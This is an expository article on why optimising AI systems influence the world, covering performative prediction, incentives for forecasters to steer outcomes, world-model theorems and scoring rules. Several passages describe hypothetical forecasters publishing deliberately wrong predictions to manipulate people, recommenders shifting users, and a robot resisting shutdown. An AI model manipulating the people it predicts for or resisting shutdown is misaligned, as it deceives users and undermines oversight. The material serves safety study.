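# Prediction and control as goals of AI systems: why optimising systems influence the world, and how that influence might be limited

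## What it means for an AI system to predict, control and optimise

An AI system predicts when it estimates something it has not observed, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the next word of a sentence. It has control when it can bring about chosen outcomes in a range of circumstances, as an autopilot holds an altitude in changing winds. Developers obtain both abilities through optimisation, which means selecting actions, outputs or a model's internal settings because they score well on some measure.

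Researchers in AI safety study the links between prediction, control and optimisation for two reasons. First, a system that pursues almost any outcome tends to do better if it can foresee and influence events. The thesis of instrumental convergence extends this to survival and resources, which would help with many different final goals. Second, a system that developers score only on its predictions can sometimes score better by influencing the events it predicts. People disagree about how far either claim holds for the systems that are actually built, partly because they use the same word for several different things.

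### Objectives, policies and training

Suppose a company runs a system that forecasts traffic. Each evening the system publishes how many minutes the next morning's drive over a certain bridge will take. The objective is the quantity by which the company scores the system's behaviour, here the size of the forecast's error. The policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed (the weather, the calendar, last week's traffic) to what it does, here publishing a number.

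The company's customers want an easier morning commute. That is hard to measure, so the company uses accuracy as a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. But a forecast can be accurate without making the commute easier. If it predicts a two-hour jam correctly to the minute, it gets a perfect score even though everyone is late for work.

Most modern systems get their policies from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in deep learning an algorithm adjusts a network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, when the network makes mistakes. Supervised learning does this with examples labelled with the right answer. The company would give its model data from several thousand past mornings, each with the recorded driving time, and the algorithm would adjust the weights until the model's answers were close to the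 recorded times. The model's answers during training cannot affect how long those drives took.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards and penalties rather than from correct answers. The system tries something, a person or a program returns a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers of language models reward outputs that people prefer and outputs that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics or programming. The reward may depend on an action's effects on the world, often by design. For example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for a tidy room is supposed to change the room.

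The contrast between the two methods is less clear in use. Supervised learning normally assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source, which means the model cannot influence its data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that developers commonly deploy systems where this assumption fails. If the company retrains its forecaster every week on the previous week's traffic, and those drivers had read the forecasts, then the training data depends partly on the model.

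### Predictors, systems selected for their effects, and agents

If the company kept each forecast secret and checked it the next day, the forecast would be what the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954) called a private prediction. A public prediction, by contrast, can alter the course of events. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) takes up this distinction and illustrates, without traffic data, how a public forecast can defeat itself: a service predicts a quiet road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills. A prediction whose announcement or use changes its own outcome is called a performative prediction.

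Opening the drawer gives the model's rule consequences but doesn't change the rule or its weights. Something can have consequences, even very convenient ones, without existing because of them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

If the company selects among versions of the forecaster by their results, it may favour one that changes how people drive. Suppose it runs fifty versions in fifty similar cities, keeps the one with the smallest average error over three months, and copies it everywhere. A version can have the smallest error because it models traffic better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also have the smallest error because its forecasts happen to push drivers into regular habits that are easier to forecast, which they call steering. The company measures only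 the error, so its procedure rewards both equally. The selected version need not contain a plan or any representation of drivers.

An agent that plans towards outcomes predicts the results of different actions and chooses one for its results. Such an agent might calculate that a cheerful forecast on Monday will fill the bridge by Friday, and publish it for that reason. The word "agent" is generally used much more loosely, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that it has no widely accepted definition. The paper uses a spectrum based on five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, emphasises that agents, unlike earlier generative models, can directly affect their environment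 and the systems they connect to. On this view, access to the traffic lights would bring the forecaster much closer to being an agent, whether or not it plans.

Kenton and colleagues propose a sharper test, on which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat taken together with the process that created it passes. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their policies are frozen after training. Retraining in the altered world would yield a different policy, but the old one would carry on as before. In the traffic service, the pressure to steer drivers can therefore come from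 the company's regular retraining, even though the model running on any given morning is a fixed formula.

Today's language models pass through all of these conditions during development. Pre-training produces a predictor of text. Reinforcement learning then selects outputs for the reward they receive, and developers may add what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls scaffolding, which is software around the model that allows it to plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. The remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" therefore describes the pre-trained model well, but we can infer little from it about the finished product.

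### The scope of optimisation

What the forecaster could gain by influencing traffic depends on the scope of its optimisation: which outcomes count, how far ahead they count, which channels the system may use to influence them, and how strongly it optimises. Developers choose much of this scope, sometimes without noticing.

The forecaster's incentives depend on which outcomes count. If only the forecast error on the bridge counts, a jam and an empty road are equally good so long as they are predictable. If the company also counts how many people open the app each day, alarming forecasts may start to score better, because worried drivers check twice. If it counts total driving time across the city, the forecaster does better by spreading drivers over several roads. Most people would welcome that, even though some of the published forecasts would then be deliberately wrong. Counting more outcomes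 is therefore not always worse. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions, where the error is welcome because a successful warning prevents the crash it predicted.

These invented figures illustrate the effect of the time horizon. Suppose traffic on the bridge is erratic and honest forecasts are off by 10 minutes each day. Suppose also that five days of falsely optimistic forecasts, each off by 20 minutes, would permanently attract so many commuters that the bridge would jam the same way every morning. Later forecasts would then be off by only 2 minutes.

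| Period over which the company adds up the misses | Honest forecasts | Five cheerful forecasts, then honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 10 working days | 100 minutes | 110 minutes |
| 20 working days | 200 minutes | 130 minutes |

A cheerful forecast starts to benefit the system on the twelfth working day. If the company scores each day separately and trains the system on that day's score alone, a cheerful forecast never helps, because it lowers today's score and raises only later ones. Researchers call a system myopic when its training counts only the immediate reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show: no single recommendation can make a user addicted, but a capable system that optimises over many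 steps could shift the user gradually.

The system can influence traffic through the forecast it publishes, but also through personal messages to drivers or control of the traffic lights. An agent with an email account could ask the roads department to close a lane. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power over people will probably have little to gain from changing them, whereas one that can influence them easily will often have more to gain. They describe two ways to limit this influence. Designers can restrict what the system is able to do, or they can have it optimise using a deliberately false model of the world in which its outputs have no effect on some part of that world. If the model assumes that no driver reads the forecasts, the system gains nothing within the model by using them to steer drivers, however long its time horizon.

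Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection favours high scores over what an unselected system would do. Increasing it does not change the available gain, but makes selection more likely to find it. Choosing the better of two formulas that an engineer wrote by hand is weak pressure, and if neither formula steers drivers, the winner will not either. Searching through millions of parameter settings, scored on live traffic over many months, is strong pressure and might find a pattern of forecasts that no engineer would have thought of.

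### Incentives, learned tendencies and intentions

An incentive for a behaviour exists when that behaviour would improve the score. With a twenty-day horizon, the incentive for cheerful forecasts exists even if no forecaster ever issues one. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity, or because training settled on a solution that was good enough but not the best.

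Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present when the behaviour would raise performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued when the learner performs the behaviour. These distinctions matter in practice because a change of training method can reveal an incentive that was already present. Suppose the company trains each forecaster on one day's error at a time, which hides the incentive to steer. Then an engineer adds an outer loop that copies the most accurate forecasters once a month and discards the rest. The objective is still accuracy, but selection now depends on the consequences of forecasts over a month, which can reveal the incentive to steer.

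The tendency a system learns can also depart from the incentive in the other direction. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and a coin lies at the far right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that a correct objective does not guarantee the intended goal. The agent was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin, so the incentives alone would have suggested that it would learn to seek coins. Instead, it learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was during training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did learn to seek them. Researchers call the first agent's failure goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from misspecification, where the objective itself is wrong.

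Intention is the hardest of these notions to define. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it with a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to cause the outcome as well. Alice would not water her plants if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. The test also applies to a forecaster that publishes an optimistic traffic forecast, after which a jam forms. If the forecaster would have published an honest forecast had the jam been guaranteed either way, it published the optimistic one to cause the jam. If it would still have published the optimistic one, the jam was a side effect, quite possibly of an ordinary error. The definition also covers instrumental goals, which are pursued because they help to achieve something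 else. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can deliver coffee intends to resist.

The test is attractive mainly because it needs no access to a system's inner workings. Ward and colleagues apply it to CoinRun, where the ordinary agent kept running to the end of the level even when they placed the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. They also apply it to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When told to make the user say "banana", the model stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

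In another of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused the same request when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have changed how the model interpreted the text, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. The method works only when the experimenter's understanding of the situation matches the system's, which is difficult to check with language models.

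Carroll and colleagues use a different criterion, whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, and they add that this makes no claim about minds or moral status. These distinctions matter little to the commuters stuck on the bridge, but they affect the choice of remedy. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, from mistakes, such as overloading a power line that the system did not know needed repair. They expect ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, to deal with most mistakes. For knowing harm, they recommend defences that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Their sense of "knowingly" is broad, though, and includes instinctive biases left by training. A forecaster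 that steers drivers by habit will probably stop when the company closes the channel it uses, while one that plans may find another channel.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A formal proof can establish that an incentive exists for every system that meets its assumptions, but not that a given training run will produce a system that acts on it. Experiments can show that a particular training method produces a particular tendency and, by changing one condition at a time, can show why. Many take place in small simulated worlds, however, so the size of the effect may not be the same elsewhere. The effect of a deployed forecaster on people has to be measured directly, for instance by comparing drivers who saw the forecast with drivers who did not. That comparison would not show whether anyone had selected the forecaster for steering. Such measurements are also hard to get.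 Carroll and colleagues remark that outsiders need permission from a recommender system's owner, and that owners rarely grant it when the findings could embarrass them. A case report can establish that something happened outside the laboratory at least once, but seldom how often it happens or what caused it. The evidence on AI risks in general is similarly uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust empirical evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

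## Formal arguments that control requires prediction

A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything, but a robot fetching a part from another building by an unfamiliar route presumably needs some idea of where its movements will take it. Researchers have been trying since at least 1970 to prove when control requires prediction. The famous early result is rather weak. Recent results are much stronger, but they apply to agents that can pursue many different goals over several steps.

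### The good regulator theorem

The early result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe a regulator that responds to events in a system, with the event and the response together determining an outcome. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, the bird's flight is the event, the hunter's aim is the response, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero if the same thing happens every time and highest if every outcome is equally likely.

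The proof is short. Suppose that, for the same flight, the hunter sometimes aims so as to hit and sometimes so as to miss. He could lower the entropy by shifting towards whichever outcome is more common over all his shots, so he is not an optimal regulator. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only where this doesn't change the outcome, and the simplest one follows a rule that assigns one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model, because the regulator's actions are then "the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

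This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". A hunter who misses every bird has outcomes with zero entropy, just like one who hits every bird. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the rule can also be trivial, since it may assign the same response to every event. For example, a hunter who has strung a net across the whole valley can sit still whichever way the bird flies. John Wentworth, who has tried to repair the theorem, writes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely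 to hold in real-world settings.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that does cover every good regulator. It defines a set of acceptable situations, each made up of a state of the agent and a state of its surroundings. An agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the situation stays acceptable for ever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from sensor readings much as a careful reasoner would.

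However, the theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that a doorstop has a model, as does a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, and say that models can be more or less trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always start by building a model. To prove that an agent has a substantial model, one has to require that it do more than succeed at a single task.

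### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind require the agent to succeed at many tasks. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, called transition probabilities. They define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities whose error stays within a known limit. The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes a goal and the history so far as input and returns an action.

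A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

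The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomise. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it was trained. The central idea is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and watch which one it pursues.

Suppose a robot can push or pull a door that is either open or closed. Pulling an open door closes it, and pushing an open door leaves it open. But the door sticks, so pushing it when it is closed opens it only 60% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this probability can infer it from the robot's choices.

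The door starts open. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can push first and then open the closed door at most *k* times in five attempts, or pull first and then open it more than *k* times in five. The robot cannot change how often the door sticks, so its only real decision is whether to push or pull first, which commits it to one of the two options.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings (push first) | Chance of more than *k* openings (pull first) | Better first action |
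|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% | pull |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | pull |
| 2 | 32% | 68% | pull |
| 3 | 66% | 34% | push |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | push |

A robot that always picks the better option switches from pulling to pushing at *k* = 3. To estimate the probability, Richens and colleagues subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of attempts. With five attempts, that gives 2.5/5, or 0.5, fairly close to the true 0.6. With 100 attempts, the robot would switch at 60 and the estimate would be 0.595. The observer can make this estimate from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

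Suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.6, meaning it may choose an option with only 40% of the better option's chance of success. With five attempts, it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. But with 100 attempts, the same robot would have to switch between 57 and 63, and the estimate would lie between 0.565 and 0.625.

The general result is a limit on the error, where *p* is the true probability, *p̂* the estimate, *n* the depth of the goals and *δ* the failure rate:

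$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt at the door adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one, so five attempts give a goal of depth 11 and 100 attempts give a depth of 201. This increase in depth lowers the careless robot's limit from about 0.35 to about 0.08. A higher failure rate raises the limit, but greater depth can always offset this if the failure rate is below 1. So even an agent that usually fails at long tasks must have an accurate model if it achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate at every depth.

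The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. Suppose the door comes off its hinges once in a thousand pushes. At depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.6, the permitted error for that event is about 0.005, five times its actual probability. The robot could treat the accident as impossible and still stay within the limit. A capable agent may therefore have a good model of what usually happens but a poor one of the accidents people most want it to avoid.

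The argument also applies only to goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals about the next state without a world model. If its goal is an open door one step from now, the robot should push whether pushing works 60% of the time or 6%, so its choice can't be used to infer the probability. Such an agent could still have learned an accurate model in training, which matters for proposals to make systems safer by training them on short horizons.

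Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, so the method seems to work even in some cases the proof doesn't cover. But the researchers had built these agents with an explicit model and a planner, and the procedure recovered that model from their behaviour. The experiment is therefore no evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

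### How much of a model the theorem requires

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge in agents that perceive and act without learning explicit representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that this approach does not avoid the difficulty of modelling the world, because training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They acknowledge that an agent will have to keep learning while it acts if the world is too complicated to model in advance.

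Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the transition probabilities, in the sense that someone with enough patience could work them out from the agent's choices. They say this doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that the agent consults anything like an internal model.

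Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always gets at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With five attempts, "at most two openings" covers 16 sequences of successes and failures. A choice between two sequences, such as three openings in a row or two failures in a row, can be enough.

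The result also extends to agents that see only part of their environment, or none of it. After its first action, a robot that cannot see the door can do no better than push and pull at random, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Its first action still depends on how often the door sticks. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and notes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. It might also fail if the agent is penalised for slowness. The robot has to know how likely the door is to stick and calculate with that probability, but it cannot tell whether the door is open. Most people mean much more than this by understanding one's surroundings.

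### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that control is itself a kind of prediction. According to his theory of active inference, an organism has a model of what causes its sensations, and perception and action both reduce free energy. Free energy is roughly a measure of how badly the model fits those sensations. As *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* puts it, "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises."

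Suppose a system expects a room to be at 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 17. It can remove the error by revising its expectation to 17, which is perception, or by running the heater until the thermometer reads 20, which makes the original prediction true. If the system holds its expectation firmly enough, it will run the heater, and the expectation then works much like a goal.

An obvious objection is that an organism that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, takes the limited appeal of this choice as a sign that perception and action have some further point. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply that surprise is relative to the organism's own model. The model includes expectations from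 evolution and learning, such as being well fed and hydrated, so most organisms would find being shut up in the dark very surprising.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among nine ordinary scenes. Surprise is the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so in base 2 the surprise is 6.6 bits for each moment of darkness and 3.2 bits for each ordinary scene. The animal's average surprise is therefore about twice as high in a dark room as outside, even though the dark room never changes. If the model instead gives darkness a probability of 50%, the surprise is 1 bit for darkness and 4.2 bits for each ordinary scene, so the animal should stay in the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests that a bat might behave this way.

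The reply answers the objection, but an animal's expectations now provide most of the explanation. If the first animal could simply learn to expect darkness, the room would stop being surprising and the objection would return, so some expectations have to stay fixed despite the evidence. An outsider also cannot tell which rooms an animal will leave without first knowing what it expects. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, minimising free energy amounts to fitting a model to the world, and it also means obtaining valued outcomes only if preferences are built in. Active inference therefore describes how a predictor with preferences could exercise control, but doesn't derive those preferences from accuracy alone.

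### Why prediction need not bring control

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent competent at many goals must have a model of its environment. A model alone does not supply a goal. A planner could use a complete table of transition probabilities to open a door or to keep it shut, and nothing in the table makes either outcome preferable. To build a competent agent from a model, a developer has to add an objective, a procedure for choosing actions and some means of carrying them out.

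Those additions may take little extra work. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment, so a developer with a strong predictor already has much of what is needed to build an agent. Some safety proposals nonetheless depend on leaving the additions out and building only passive oracles, which are essentially world models. A separate problem is whether rewarding a predictor for accuracy might itself lead it to influence events, which depends on whether its predictions can change its score.

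## When a predictor scores better by changing what it predicts

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy reliably, because a forecast with enough authority would lead people to act and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount two replies from 1954, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Both argued that a public forecast can still come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

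Suppose a website announces the probability *p* that a concert will sell out, and people who see a high number hurry to buy tickets. The concert then sells out with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. If the site announces 90%, the true chance is 74%, so the forecast is too high, and if it announces 10%, the true chance is 26%, so the forecast is too low. Somewhere in between, the forecast must be right, in this case at 50%. A forecast that is correct once its own effect is counted is called a fixed point.

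The 1954 argument shows that an accurate public forecast exists, but a forecaster may score better by publishing a different forecast.

### Why the accurate forecast can score worst

Suppose the site's owner scores each forecast by its squared error, counting a sell-out as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. The expected loss is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2 = 0.20 + 0.20p - 0.20p^2$$

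This loss is also the sum of *f*(1 − *f*), which measures how uncertain the event is, and (*p* − *f*)², which measures how wrong the forecast is.

| Announced probability | True probability | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.010 | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.010 | 0.2375 |
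| 100% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The only accurate forecast has the highest expected loss. The forecasts with the lowest expected loss are 0% and 100%, though each is wrong by 20 percentage points. Announcing that a sell-out is certain leads enough people to buy tickets to make the result more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it.

This depends on how strongly the forecast influences the event. If the fixed point stays at 50% and *f* has slope *α*, the expected loss becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2*α*)(*p* − 0.5)².

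| Slope *α* | Loss at 50% | Loss at 0% or 100% | Best forecast | Error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% | none |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | all equal | from none to 25 points |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0% or 100% | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0% or 100% | 10 points |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% or 100% | none |

The site gains by steering only if the slope is above one half. Above that, the best forecast becomes more accurate as the site's influence grows. With a slope of 1, every forecast fulfils itself, so the site can forecast a sell-out with certainty and always be right. A perfect record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster does not influence events.

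A fixed point of exactly 50% is a special case, because uncertainty peaks there and a small push hardly changes it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced the machine-learning theory of performative prediction, use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast, the accurate forecast is 75%. But a forecast of 83% scores best, although it makes the true chance only 77%, so even a slope of 0.2 can reward some exaggeration.

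The incentive also exists when a forecast makes the predicted event less likely. If predicting a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere, the chance of a jam might be 0.875 − 0.25*p*, where *p* is the announced probability. The accurate forecast is then 70%, but the forecaster scores best by announcing about 67%, which raises the true chance to 71% and makes traffic slightly more predictable.

### Stability, optimality and retraining

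Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extend this reasoning from a single probability to models with many parameters, written *θ*. Their central concept is the distribution map, which gives the distribution of data, 𝒟(*θ*), that results from deploying the model with parameters *θ*. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its deployment produces.

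A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced. In the concert example, 50% is stable because half the concerts then sell out, and no other number fits those records better. The optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%. A developer can check stability using data from the current model, but generally can't use that data to tell how another model would perform after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data a stable model produces contradicts it.

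Stable points matter in practice because repeated retraining often leads to them. Suppose the website starts by announcing 90% and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the sell-out rate observed over many concerts. Its forecasts are 90%, 74%, 64%, 59% and 55%, and each step closes two fifths of the remaining gap to 50%.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge in this way if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

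Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move for a given change in the model's parameters. The quantity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and *β* measures how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change. For squared error on a single probability, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the slope of *f* must be between −1 and 1.

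If the chance of the event were 1 − *p*, retraining would move the forecast from 90% to 10%, back to 90%, and so on forever, although 50% is a fixed point. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a variant of retraining that prevents large jumps between rounds. If the forecaster in this example moved only halfway to the new value each time, it would reach 50% in one step.

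Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under suitable conditions, including that the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In the concert example, however, the stable forecast is as far as possible from both optimal ones, so retraining converges on the forecast with the worst possible score.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express their distinction between learning and steering as an identity. If the current model is *φ* and the new one is *θ*, the new model's performative risk is

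$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

The first term measures how well the new model fits current conditions, which learning improves. The term in brackets measures steering, the change in loss that comes from shifting the data. If the website raises its forecast from 50% to 100%, its loss under current conditions rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but the rush for tickets then lowers it by 0.30, to 0.20. The new forecast is a worse description of how concertgoers were behaving, and the loss fell only because the forecast changed their behaviour. An owner who sees only the final figure will think that the forecasts have improved.

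### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

One response is to judge forecasts by calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, for instance on 70% of the occasions when it gives a 70% chance. The 1954 argument for fixed points required a continuous response, but many real decisions involve thresholds. A school might give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off, so a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect.

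*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are achievable even then. The result covers forecasts that affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, such as a pupil's past grades. In each round, Perdomo's example algorithm chooses a forecast for which past errors cancel out, giving more weight to errors from cases with similar features and forecasts. After *n* rounds, the final forecaster picks one of the *n* resulting rules at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth.

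Perdomo then shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose that when the forecast is *p*, the chance of the event is *p* + 0.01 if *p* is at most 50%, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it is right on average, and can pass any calibration test that doesn't depend on the tiny gap between the two numbers. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst available. If it always forecast 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the expected squared error would be only 0.01.

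Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them, since people predict disease in order to cure it and poverty in order to relieve it. This is reasonable as long as someone has chosen which outcomes to steer towards. In Perdomo's example, announcing 100% also has a loss of 0.01, so if the event were a patient's death, squared error would not favour survival over death. Developers can use a loss that favours particular outcomes, as Perdomo notes, but they must then decide which outcomes are good, and some of them turned to pure predictors to avoid that decision.

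### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest forecasts score best when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Another is the logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

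Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens without that assumption. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public, so the honest forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Unlike Perdomo, they generally prefer honest forecasts to better-scoring alternatives, because people can rely on an honest forecast when making decisions.

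Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point other than a certainty, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where that is the only fixed point and some dishonest forecast scores better. They also show that if the response *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero. This happens because the penalty for inaccuracy is very small near a fixed point. Under squared error, halving the shift away from a fixed point cuts the penalty to a quarter but still leaves about half the effect on the event. When the shift is small enough, the gain from influencing the event is therefore larger than the penalty, unless the score happens to be flat at that point.

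They also limit how dishonest the best forecast can be:

$$\|p - f(p)\| \le \frac{\|Df(p)\|\,\|g(p)\|}{\gamma_p}$$

The left side is the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities. On the right, *Df* measures how strongly forecasts influence events. If an honest forecaster's expected score is plotted against the probability of the event, *g* is the slope of the curve and *γ* is a lower limit on its curvature. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the inaccuracy can be at most half the slope of *f*. In the concert example, this bound is 30 percentage points and the actual inaccuracy is 20.

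The logarithmic rule does somewhat better, reducing the error from 20 points to about 13. It gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens, so the website would no longer announce 0% or 100%. Its highest-scoring forecasts would be about 84% or 16%, and after an announcement of 84% the concert would sell out 70% of the time.

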